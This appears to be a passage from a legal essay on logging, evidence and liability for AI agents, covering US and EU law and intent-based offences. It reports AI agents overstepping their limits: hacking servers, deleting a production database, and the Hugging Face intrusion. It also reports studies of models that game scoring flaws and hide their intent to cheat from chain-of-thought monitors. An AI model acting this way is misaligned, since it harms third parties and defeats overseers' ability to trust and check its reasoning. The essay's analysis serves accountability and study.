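In the earlier email case, the firm lost an hour of its grant log during a storage migration. If the firm had no reason to expect a dispute, a court would not sanction it under Rule 37(e). If it had already received a complaint about tx-31, it should have protected the log. If it was careless, the court could order measures to cure the harm, but a presumption against the firm would require proof that someone intended to deprive the other party of the evidence.

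Rule 37(e) applies only when evidence has been lost, so it gives no remedy against a company whose harness never recorded tool calls. It also gives none against a company that automatically deletes logs after 30 days, if the company had no reason to expect a claim within that time. People who don't yet know that an agent caused their loss can't warn the company to keep the logs.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

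The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is stricter about missing evidence. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim compensation from a manufacturer for harm that a defective product causes, without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

Suppose an agent that tidies a family's computer deletes their photographs. The directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use professionally, so the family could claim for a material loss such as the cost of recovering the files. They would normally have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss, but the manufacturer might have the only detailed log.

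Under Article 9, once the family had presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets and other confidential information. Article 10 then requires the court to presume that the agent was defective in any of these situations:

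- The manufacturer failed to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The agent didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the loss during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the agent was defective and the loss is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the loss. If the case is so technically complex that the claimant would find proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

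Deleting or withholding a log is therefore riskier for a manufacturer than under Rule 37(e), because the family needn't prove why the manufacturer failed to disclose it. A manufacturer that never kept a log could still argue that it had nothing "at its disposal". The directive's recitals partly address this, but only for products that are legally required to have a logging function. They give the lack of that function as an example of breaching safety requirements.

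The directive wouldn't help the car rental firms in the PocketOS case, because only individuals can claim and the lost data was for professional use. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so the buyer of the unwanted trail shoes couldn't use it. Its disclosure duty applies to defendants such as manufacturers and importers, and a company that only uses an agent is normally neither. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI liability law with disclosure duties for users of high-risk systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

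### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and some police work. Annex I covers AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An agent that pays timber invoices or maintains a car rental database would usually be in neither group.

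The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | provider, when designing the system | the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | provider | keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
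| 26 | deployer | monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives the postponed dates.

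Article 12 requires logs to help identify risks, support monitoring after sale and let deployers monitor how the system operates. It specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

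For an agent that screens job applicants, Article 12 doesn't expressly require a log of the details of each tool call, the recruiter's instructions or the grant under which the agent acted. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* criticises the article more broadly for not specifying which records would settle a particular claim. Article 12 also doesn't require hash chains, copies outside the operator's control or a comparison with an independent record. An employer could therefore satisfy its wording with a log that couldn't show whether the agent had permission to reject an applicant.

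The retention period may also be too short. Under the Product Liability Directive, people generally have three years to sue after they discover the damage, the defect and who is responsible, up to a limit of ten years after the product reached the market. A company could lawfully delete a log after six months and receive a claim two years later. The phrase "under its control" is also unclear when a deployer can view an agent's logs only through a vendor's website. The two companies may disagree about who must keep the logs, so they should settle this in their contract.

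### Logging standards

Technical standards are meant to supply some of the missing detail. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner IEC have drafted ISO/IEC 24970, which describes common logging functions for AI systems and a model for the information a log contains. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have worked on adopting it and are also drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

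Using these standards is voluntary, but if the EU publishes a reference to a European standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow that standard are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. If a standard required logs to record only the name of the tool an agent used, a provider could be presumed to comply without recording how much money its agent sent or to whom.

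*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* makes the same criticism of Article 12 and of the draft guidance it examined in September 2026. A general standard probably can't specify the right records for every claim, because the records needed depend on the policy, but it could require each provider to list the claims its logs are supposed to support and the fields needed to check them.

### Data protection

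The detail that makes a log useful as evidence often includes personal data. An agent that reads a company's email may log messages from customers, job applicants and employees' relatives, none of whom agreed to deal with an agent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to collect only the personal data necessary for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires.

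The GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data in logs to meet a legal obligation, and to refuse a request to erase data that it needs for a legal claim. A company that must keep logs for six months under the AI Act therefore has a clear legal basis for doing so. Keeping every prompt and document for ten years in case somebody sues would be much harder to justify. Erasing the contents of a log after a set period, as aiAuthZ does, protects privacy but can destroy evidence.

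A lawsuit can override a company's normal deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US judge hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments. Its obligation to preserve new conversations ended in September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

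Preserving a record for a lawsuit can also affect whether it is admissible. Dore, in *Forced Preservation*, argues that the usual reasons for trusting business records are weaker when a company kept a record only because it expected a lawsuit. This argument has less force for a machine-generated log, which doesn't need the business-records exception, but it could matter for messages and approval notes that people typed into the log.

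### Who can obtain the logs

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant records from the other through discovery and can subpoena them from outsiders such as a bank. These records can include conversations with AI systems. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a case over a fatal explosion in Houston, in which an expert witness for the manufacturer 3M handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during questioning. He had asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury assigned 3M 30% of the fault. In another case, a federal magistrate judge ordered a party to produce its expert's prompts, but the order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

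Discovery normally begins only after somebody has sued, but a person harmed by an agent may need the log to work out whom to sue. Regulators can sometimes get logs earlier. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give authorities access to the logs it controls if they make a reasoned request. People affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems can demand an explanation of the system's role, but the Act gives them no general right to see the log.

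The GDPR gives individuals a right to a copy of their personal data, which can include parts of a log. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, a customer who also worked there asked who had looked at his account data. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches. He could obtain the names of the employees who made them only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the employees' own rights had to be taken into account. By the same reasoning, a person whose file an agent opened could probably learn when and why it did so. An agent has no privacy rights, but its identifier might reveal which employee was using it.

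People can make such a request only if they know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator may have a complete technical record while the affected person has no notice, no identifier for the action and no way to request a correction. Only one of the 63 papers and documents they examined clearly described a way to challenge an action. They recommend giving different people different views of the same record. An auditor might need the permissions and policy versions, while an affected person might need only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to have it corrected.

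An extract would protect other people's data better than the whole log, but the operator would choose what to include. An auditor with access to the full record could check that the extract was accurate and omitted nothing relevant. Companies that suffer losses, such as the car rental firms, can't use the GDPR's right of access because it belongs to individuals. Unless they sue, they would usually need a contract that already gives them access to the logs.

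## Whether accountability can leave out intent

A complete set of logs may not settle a case if the law depends on why somebody acted. Contract law mostly avoids this problem by judging words and conduct as they would appear to others, though the decision in Quoine v B2C2 depended on what a programmer knew. How much intent matters varies far more across accidents, fraud and crime.

### Holmes's external standard

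In *The Common Law* (1881), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made the classic case for judging conduct from the outside. He imagined a man born hasty and awkward who keeps hurting his neighbours by accident. The courts of heaven may make allowances for him, Holmes wrote, but his neighbours suffer as much from his slips as they would from guilty neglect. The law therefore compares his behaviour with that of a person of ordinary prudence, whether or not he was doing his best.

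Holmes extended this test to much of the criminal law, but he still considered actual intent where an act is harmless in itself and the danger lies in what comes next. Striking a match beside a haystack does no damage, but it is an attempted crime if the person means to burn the haystack, even if they notice a witness and blow the match out. A perfect record of the match would be the same with or without that intent.

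He also didn't think people should pay for all the harm they cause. Without a good reason to shift a loss, he would leave it with the victim. His standard therefore supports liability for carelessness more than liability without fault, and it still takes account of the circumstances known to the person who caused the harm.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, apply similar reasoning to AI in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many rules on speech, copyright and crime make liability depend on what an actor meant or knew. If AI programs have no intentions, a company might escape these rules by replacing an employee with a program.

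Ayres and Balkin would close this gap with objective standards. A court can presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their acts, or it can disregard intention altogether. Under negligence, a party pays if it failed to take reasonable care, and under strict liability it pays however careful it was. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would have to meet these standards, because the program can't pay damages or go to prison.

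Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one example. In the United States, a politician who sues for defamation must normally prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for the politician, nobody at the company may have known the statement existed. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the company took reasonable care to reduce the risk of such output.

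They claim only that today's programs lack intentions, and most of their argument would still hold if later programs had them. An employer can be liable for an employee's deliberate wrongs as well as careless ones, so a company would hardly be better off if its agent had meant to cause harm.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay, in a paper for Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, would keep the concept of intent but look for it in conduct. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* lists their five factors for deciding whether to treat an agent's conduct as intentional:

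- how far the agent went beyond what a human had directed
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its designers meant people to trust or depend on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain or reconstruct
- where it was operating, and whether the people affected were vulnerable

An investigator could assess the first two largely from an action log and an authorisation record. Repeated attempts after a refusal, for example, would be good evidence of persistence. The last two are reasons for making companies more careful and have little to do with what an agent was trying to do. A court that gave them much weight would be applying something close to an objective standard, even if it didn't call it that.

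### Defining and testing a system's intentions

Some computer scientists think an AI system's intentions can be defined precisely enough to test. Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on a simple idea. If an agent acted to bring about an outcome, then guaranteeing that outcome in advance would remove its reason for acting. In a simplified form, an agent that follows plan *π* intends outcome *X* if some other plan *π*′ satisfies

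E[*U* | *π*] ≤ E[*U* | *π*′, with *X* guaranteed to turn out as it would under *π*]

where *U* measures how well the agent achieves its goals and E is the expected value.

In the earlier example, a coding agent fixes a storage overflow by deleting the production database. Suppose the agent gains 10 from freeing the space and loses 1 from the work of deleting. Deleting the database then scores 9, and doing nothing scores 0.

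| Outcome guaranteed in advance | Score for doing nothing | Did the agent intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| the space is free | 10 | yes, as its goal |
| the database is gone, which frees the space | 10 | yes, as a means |
| customers lose their bookings, but the disk stays full | 0 | no, it was a side effect |

Under the definition, the agent intended to destroy the data but not to strand the customers. Lawyers draw similar distinctions, though under English criminal law a jury may also find that a defendant intended a side effect if it was virtually certain and the defendant knew that.

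The test does not require consciousness or access to the system's inner workings. Ward and colleagues used it to infer intentions from the behaviour of language models and of agents trained by trial and error. But an investigator would have to estimate what the agent valued or run it again with one outcome guaranteed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiments showed that a restored run can easily differ from the original. Because the test measures what an agent tends to do in a given situation, it may not explain a single unusual act. Knowing that tendency may be enough for an engineer deciding whether to retrain a model, but a customer who wants her bookings back gains little from learning that their loss was a side effect.

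### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to offer an easy way to learn their intentions. At a US Senate hearing in September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn of the research group Apollo Research recommended preserving this "chain of thought" to track agents' actions and reasoning, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave the chain of thought out of their logs.

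A model's written reasoning can mislead by leaving out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the hint came with a statement that it had been obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

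Written reasoning can still help detect misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the coding model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After heavy training of this kind, the coding model continued to cheat but no longer wrote about it.

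Work by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind helps reconcile these findings. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it needs to write out its working when a task is too hard to do in one step. OpenAI's later *Monitoring Monitorability* likewise found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A long intrusion into someone else's computer should therefore leave more traces in the reasoning than a wrong answer to a quiz. Those traces are more likely to show how the agent got in than why it wanted to, because it needs to work out the method in writing but can follow a motive without stating it.

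These experiments used models that are now well behind the strongest ones, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents. The experiments still suggest that reasoning that contains a plan to cheat is a good lead for an investigator, while innocent-looking reasoning does little to clear an agent.

Making liability depend on an agent's written reasoning would also give companies a reason to train models to make that reasoning look more innocent. Baker and colleagues' experiment shows that such training can succeed without improving the model's behaviour. Rules based on what the agent did and what it was permitted to do don't create this incentive.

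### The agent that hacked a server to book a class

In May 2026 IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a discussion paper on legal responsibility for agents. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* retells one of its examples. A user tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up at midnight for a class. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it, which leaks other people's personal information. In its reasoning trail, the agent calls the hack a serious step on which it would normally consult her, but it goes ahead because she is asleep and the class might fill up.

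This states the agent's reasons about as clearly as an investigator could hope, but the people whose data leaked don't need it to support their claim. The user gave permission to book a class. Nobody gave the agent permission to enter a server that was closed for maintenance, and the server's own log would show that the agent entered. Their claim would be just as good if the trail had been blank or had recorded a false belief that the server's owner had agreed.

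The trail is more useful for dividing responsibility among the companies and people behind the agent. If it refers to a rule about asking before acting, the developer could use it to show that it tried to build in a safeguard. The user could use the same passage to show that she had reason to expect the agent to ask her. A lawyer for the victims might reply that the developer relied on a rule the agent could override whenever asking was inconvenient. All three would be using the agent's words to argue about what people should have done.

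Foreseeability also matters in this example, because people are usually liable in negligence only for kinds of harm they could have foreseen. According to The Business Times, nobody could have predicted the hack, but that claim was more plausible in May than it is now. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. A developer that has read such reports can't easily argue that a similar hack was unforeseeable.

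According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents*, the Singapore paper covers civil liability but not criminal law, so it doesn't examine whether anyone should be punished.

### Spoofing: a wrong defined by intent

Intent separates some offences from ordinary business. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order in a financial market while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. The fake order makes supply or demand look greater than it is and moves the price in the spoofer's favour.

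Suppose a trader wants to buy ten contracts cheaply. She first offers 500 for sale. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices, so she buys her ten and cancels the offer. An honest trader might also offer 500 contracts, receive unexpected news and cancel. Traders often cancel orders lawfully, so the exchange can't tell the two apart from its log of one cancelled order. Under the US statute, the difference is "the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

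A long series of orders is more revealing. In 2015, Michael Coscia, a futures trader, became the first person a US jury convicted under this statute. His software placed small orders that he wanted filled and large ones on the opposite side of the market. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of the small orders were filled but only 0.08% of the large ones. Prosecutors also called the programmer who built the software, and he testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy". The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

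An AI agent could produce the same pattern without any such instruction. If a company rewards an agent only for profit, the agent may learn through trial and error that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them is profitable. The exchange would have a complete record of the orders, and the company would have a complete record of the agent's permission to trade. Under the American statute, prosecutors would still have to find a person who intended the cancellations.

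Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a regulator can act on the effect of orders without proving their purpose. The regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and it expressly includes orders placed and cancelled by algorithms. However, the accompanying directive on criminal penalties requires countries to make market manipulation a crime only where it is serious and intentional, and leaves other cases outside that requirement. The same log may therefore support regulatory action but not a criminal conviction.

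### Eisenberg and Mango Markets

Cryptocurrency trials offer a further test, because both sides have the same public record of transactions on the blockchain. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg opened a large position on Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform that ran automatically on a blockchain. He built the position by trading with himself through two accounts, and its value was linked to the price of the platform's token, MNGO. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges, which drove its price up more than tenfold. The software treated his paper profit as collateral and let him withdraw about $110 million of other customers' deposits.

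Eisenberg publicly described this as a "highly profitable trading strategy" and maintained he had used the platform as designed. He later returned about $67 million. A New York jury convicted him in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, which requires an intent to defraud.

In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out all three of Eisenberg's convictions over Mango Markets, though the transactions themselves were not in doubt. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge found that the two commodities charges had too little connection with New York to be tried there. He entered an acquittal on wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that Eisenberg made a false statement to the platform, which had no rule against what he did. The government could still appeal the acquittal, since restoring a jury's verdict doesn't require a second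 trial, and it could still bring the commodities charges elsewhere.

The action log was sufficiently detailed, and the remaining dispute was largely about authorisation. Mango's software carried out every instruction it could process. Prosecutors treated the withdrawals as fraudulent borrowing, while the defence argued that anything the software allowed was permitted. As with the Railway token, a system's acceptance of a command was weak evidence of what its users had agreed to. A written rule against manipulating the token's price would have helped the prosecution more than further detail about the trades.

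### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno obtained about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds on the Ethereum blockchain from traders whose bots look for other people's pending orders and profit by trading just before and after them. According to the indictment, the brothers placed bait transactions to attract the bots, then sent a false digital signature to an intermediary, which released the details of the bots' trades early. They then rearranged the transactions so that the bots paid for practically worthless tokens.

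Prosecutors charged them with offences including wire fraud. Both sides at the trial in New York accepted that the transactions had taken place. The prosecution called the bait and the false signature lies, and argued that the brothers meant to cheat the traders. The defence described the brothers' conduct as a clever strategy against bots that preyed on other users, in a market where the software set the rules. The jury couldn't agree, and the judge declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. Within days, prosecutors asked for a second trial. A mistrial is neither a conviction nor an acquittal, so it didn't settle whether the signature was legally a false statement or whether the brothers intended fraud.

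The indictment's evidence of intent came from outside the blockchain. It described a planning document with four stages, one called "the bait", as well as online searches for lawyers and for the time limits on prosecuting fraud. The plan is strong evidence that nothing happened by accident. The searches are more ambiguous, because someone who had taken $25 million in 12 seconds might look for a lawyer even if they believed the trade was lawful.

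### Records of what people knew

Records can still be used to prove a person's intent when the machine's intent is disregarded. The most direct evidence is an instruction, such as Coscia's request for a decoy. A prompt telling an agent to "get the data whatever it takes" would be similar but less conclusive, because people use such phrases loosely.

Settings can also be evidence of what a person knew. Suppose Northgate's payment gateway refuses three payments above £500, and the finance manager then turns off the limit. The times of the refusals and the change, together with her account name, would be good evidence that she knew what the agent was trying to do. If the limit had been off since installation, the setting might show only that nobody had examined it. A record is therefore more useful if it shows whether a person chose the setting or it was a default, and if it keeps the previous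 value.

Warnings can show what people ignored. An alert in the manager's inbox proves that the software sent it, and a log showing that she opened it is stronger evidence that she knew about the problem. But if she received 200 alerts that day, an investigator should be as cautious about inferring knowledge from an opened alert as about inferring informed approval from a click. Knowledge is also harder to attribute to a company, because one employee may have seen the alert while another kept the agent running.

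Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) advises companies to document every decision about safeguards before making it, including the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved it. It argues that such a record can be a defence against a charge of recklessness (roughly, consciously taking an unjustified risk). But the same record could help a prosecutor, because a memo that identifies a serious risk of escape and approves the test anyway proves that somebody knew of the danger.

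A company might conclude that it is safer not to investigate. American courts partly prevent this by treating deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it, but they don't treat a mere failure to look the same way. A company that merely failed to look can still be liable for negligence if it should have discovered the danger.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Mondaq, the agents reached the open internet on 9 July and Hugging Face's production systems two days later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, describing about 17,000 actions, and OpenAI identified its own agents as responsible on 21 July. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recount that the research group METR later reported that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over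 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

No human appears to have ordered or wanted the intrusion. OpenAI attributed it to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" (quoted in Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026). At a panel in October, Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation said the agents wanted information about how OpenAI evaluated their performance because they feared that it would detect their cheating (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

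Investigators may learn a great deal from the messages about how the agents coordinated. The agents' purpose makes little difference to Hugging Face, which had to deal with the intrusion either way. The important records for OpenAI's liability are those that show what its staff knew about the agents' capabilities, who decided on the safeguards and how staff responded to warnings. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve its documents about the incident.

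Published accounts differ on whether the intrusion happened during a test or during training. Mondaq describes a test of the models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, while Mehta described a training run that lasted from May to July. The difference matters because an intrusion is easier to foresee if a company has asked models to hack and reduced their safeguards. If it happened during general training, investigators would have to examine more closely what the company had seen in the preceding weeks.

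Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had entered the production systems of three organisations during security evaluations. Mondaq reports that a misconfiguration had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been instructed that they had no access. Those models may have produced reasoning about a simulated target while attacking a real one. A rule based on the agent's apparent beliefs might excuse these intrusions and condemn OpenAI's, even if the victims' losses were the same.

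### Mental states in hacking law

The CFAA, the anti-hacking law under which Amazon sued Perplexity, fits such incidents poorly. Its section on reckless damage applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Mondaq suggests that running a capable hacking model with safeguards disabled could amount to recklessness. But a prosecutor would also need to show that a person or company intended the access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant any agent to enter Hugging Face.

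Mondaq cites the 1991 decision in United States v. Morris as support. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-replicating program that spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage he had not intended. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute required only that he intend the access, not the damage. The precedent is weaker support in OpenAI's case, because Morris had designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents inside a closed environment.

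Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to deal with such cases. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises the bill's two main rules. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability for failing to implement reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack.

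Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill that would go further and hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Rule | What a claimant or prosecutor would have to prove about someone's state of mind |
|---|---|
| CFAA, reckless damage | intended the unauthorised access and was reckless about the damage |
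| Hawley–Murphy bill, operators | knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused damage or loss |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, developers | knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| Trahan draft, developers | nothing |

In this summary, the rule for operators applies the word "recklessly" to the agent. If the word has its usual meaning, a court would have to decide whether software consciously disregarded a risk, and the parties would argue over the agent's written reasoning. A court could avoid this by comparing the agent's conduct with what a careful person would have done in its place. Hawley's own description avoids the problem by applying the word to people. In an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

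The rule for developers is easier to apply using records. "Had reason to know" is an objective standard, so test results showing that a model could break into systems would probably meet it, even if no manager had read them. Most of the argument would then be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. If OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, as Mondaq describes, it would have difficulty denying that it knew they might have such skills. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill's criminal penalties could apply only to incidents after it became law.

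The bill also deals only with hacking. According to Stanciuc, the University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil thinks that under current law nobody might be liable for an agent's act that would be a crime if a person did it. Stanciuc also mentions a fake tip that Anthropic's models sent to police during testing. False reporting is usually an offence only if somebody knew the report was false. If no human knew, nobody might be liable, and the bill would not change that.

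### Compensation and punishment

Compensating a victim often doesn't require proof of intent. The main choice is between negligence and strict liability. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard the technology as socially useful, which would leave victims to prove carelessness. Another law professor, Anat Lior, argued that victims could sometimes prove carelessness without opening the "black box". If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. A record that an agent entered a server without authorisation could support a similar inference. The inference would be weaker if the agent did so because of an attack that nobody knew how to prevent.

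Strict liability gives a company a reason to test its agent thoroughly, because it pays less if the agent causes fewer accidents. If testing reduces serious accidents from ten a year to two, a company that must pay for all of them saves the cost of eight. The main objection to strict liability in The Business Times is that this incentive disappears because a company that tests thoroughly has the same exposure as one that doesn't, but that overlooks how often each would have to pay. The incentive weakens if the company is too small to pay or if its insurer charges careful and careless customers the same premium.

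Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested a limited version at the Senate hearing. He recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected with an AI-related cyber incident, and a private right to sue over agents' cyberattacks (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would also let claimants sue developers under strict liability (Mondaq, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*).

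Intent can still affect compensation. A claim for deceit requires proof that the defendant knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Punitive damages usually depend on malice or something close to it, and many insurance policies exclude harm that the policyholder caused deliberately. Leaving out intent also doesn't settle who should pay when every agent stayed within its permissions, as in the shared fuel tank example.

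Punishment expresses blame, so the same act can deserve very different punishments depending on what the person intended. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that criminal liability generally requires a culpable mental state as well as a wrongful act, because society reserves its most severe penalties mostly for people who acted deliberately. Suppose two engineers each leave a test environment connected to the internet, one through a typing error and the other to see whether the agents would attack a competitor. The agents' logs and grants might be identical, and the competitor should be able to recover its losses in both cases, but few people would want both engineers to receive the same sentence. Keith reports that participants in the October panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent had committed an unlawful act.

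The law does make exceptions. In United States v. Park (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a national supermarket chain after rats contaminated food in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the contamination and failed to do so, not that he intended it or knew the food was contaminated. But inspectors had warned the company about the rats, and he had left the problem to subordinates. He was fined $250, whereas Murphy says his bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". The strongest evidence for a prison sentence would be records of what those executives personally knew and decided, such as a warning they had read and a safeguard they then chose to remove.
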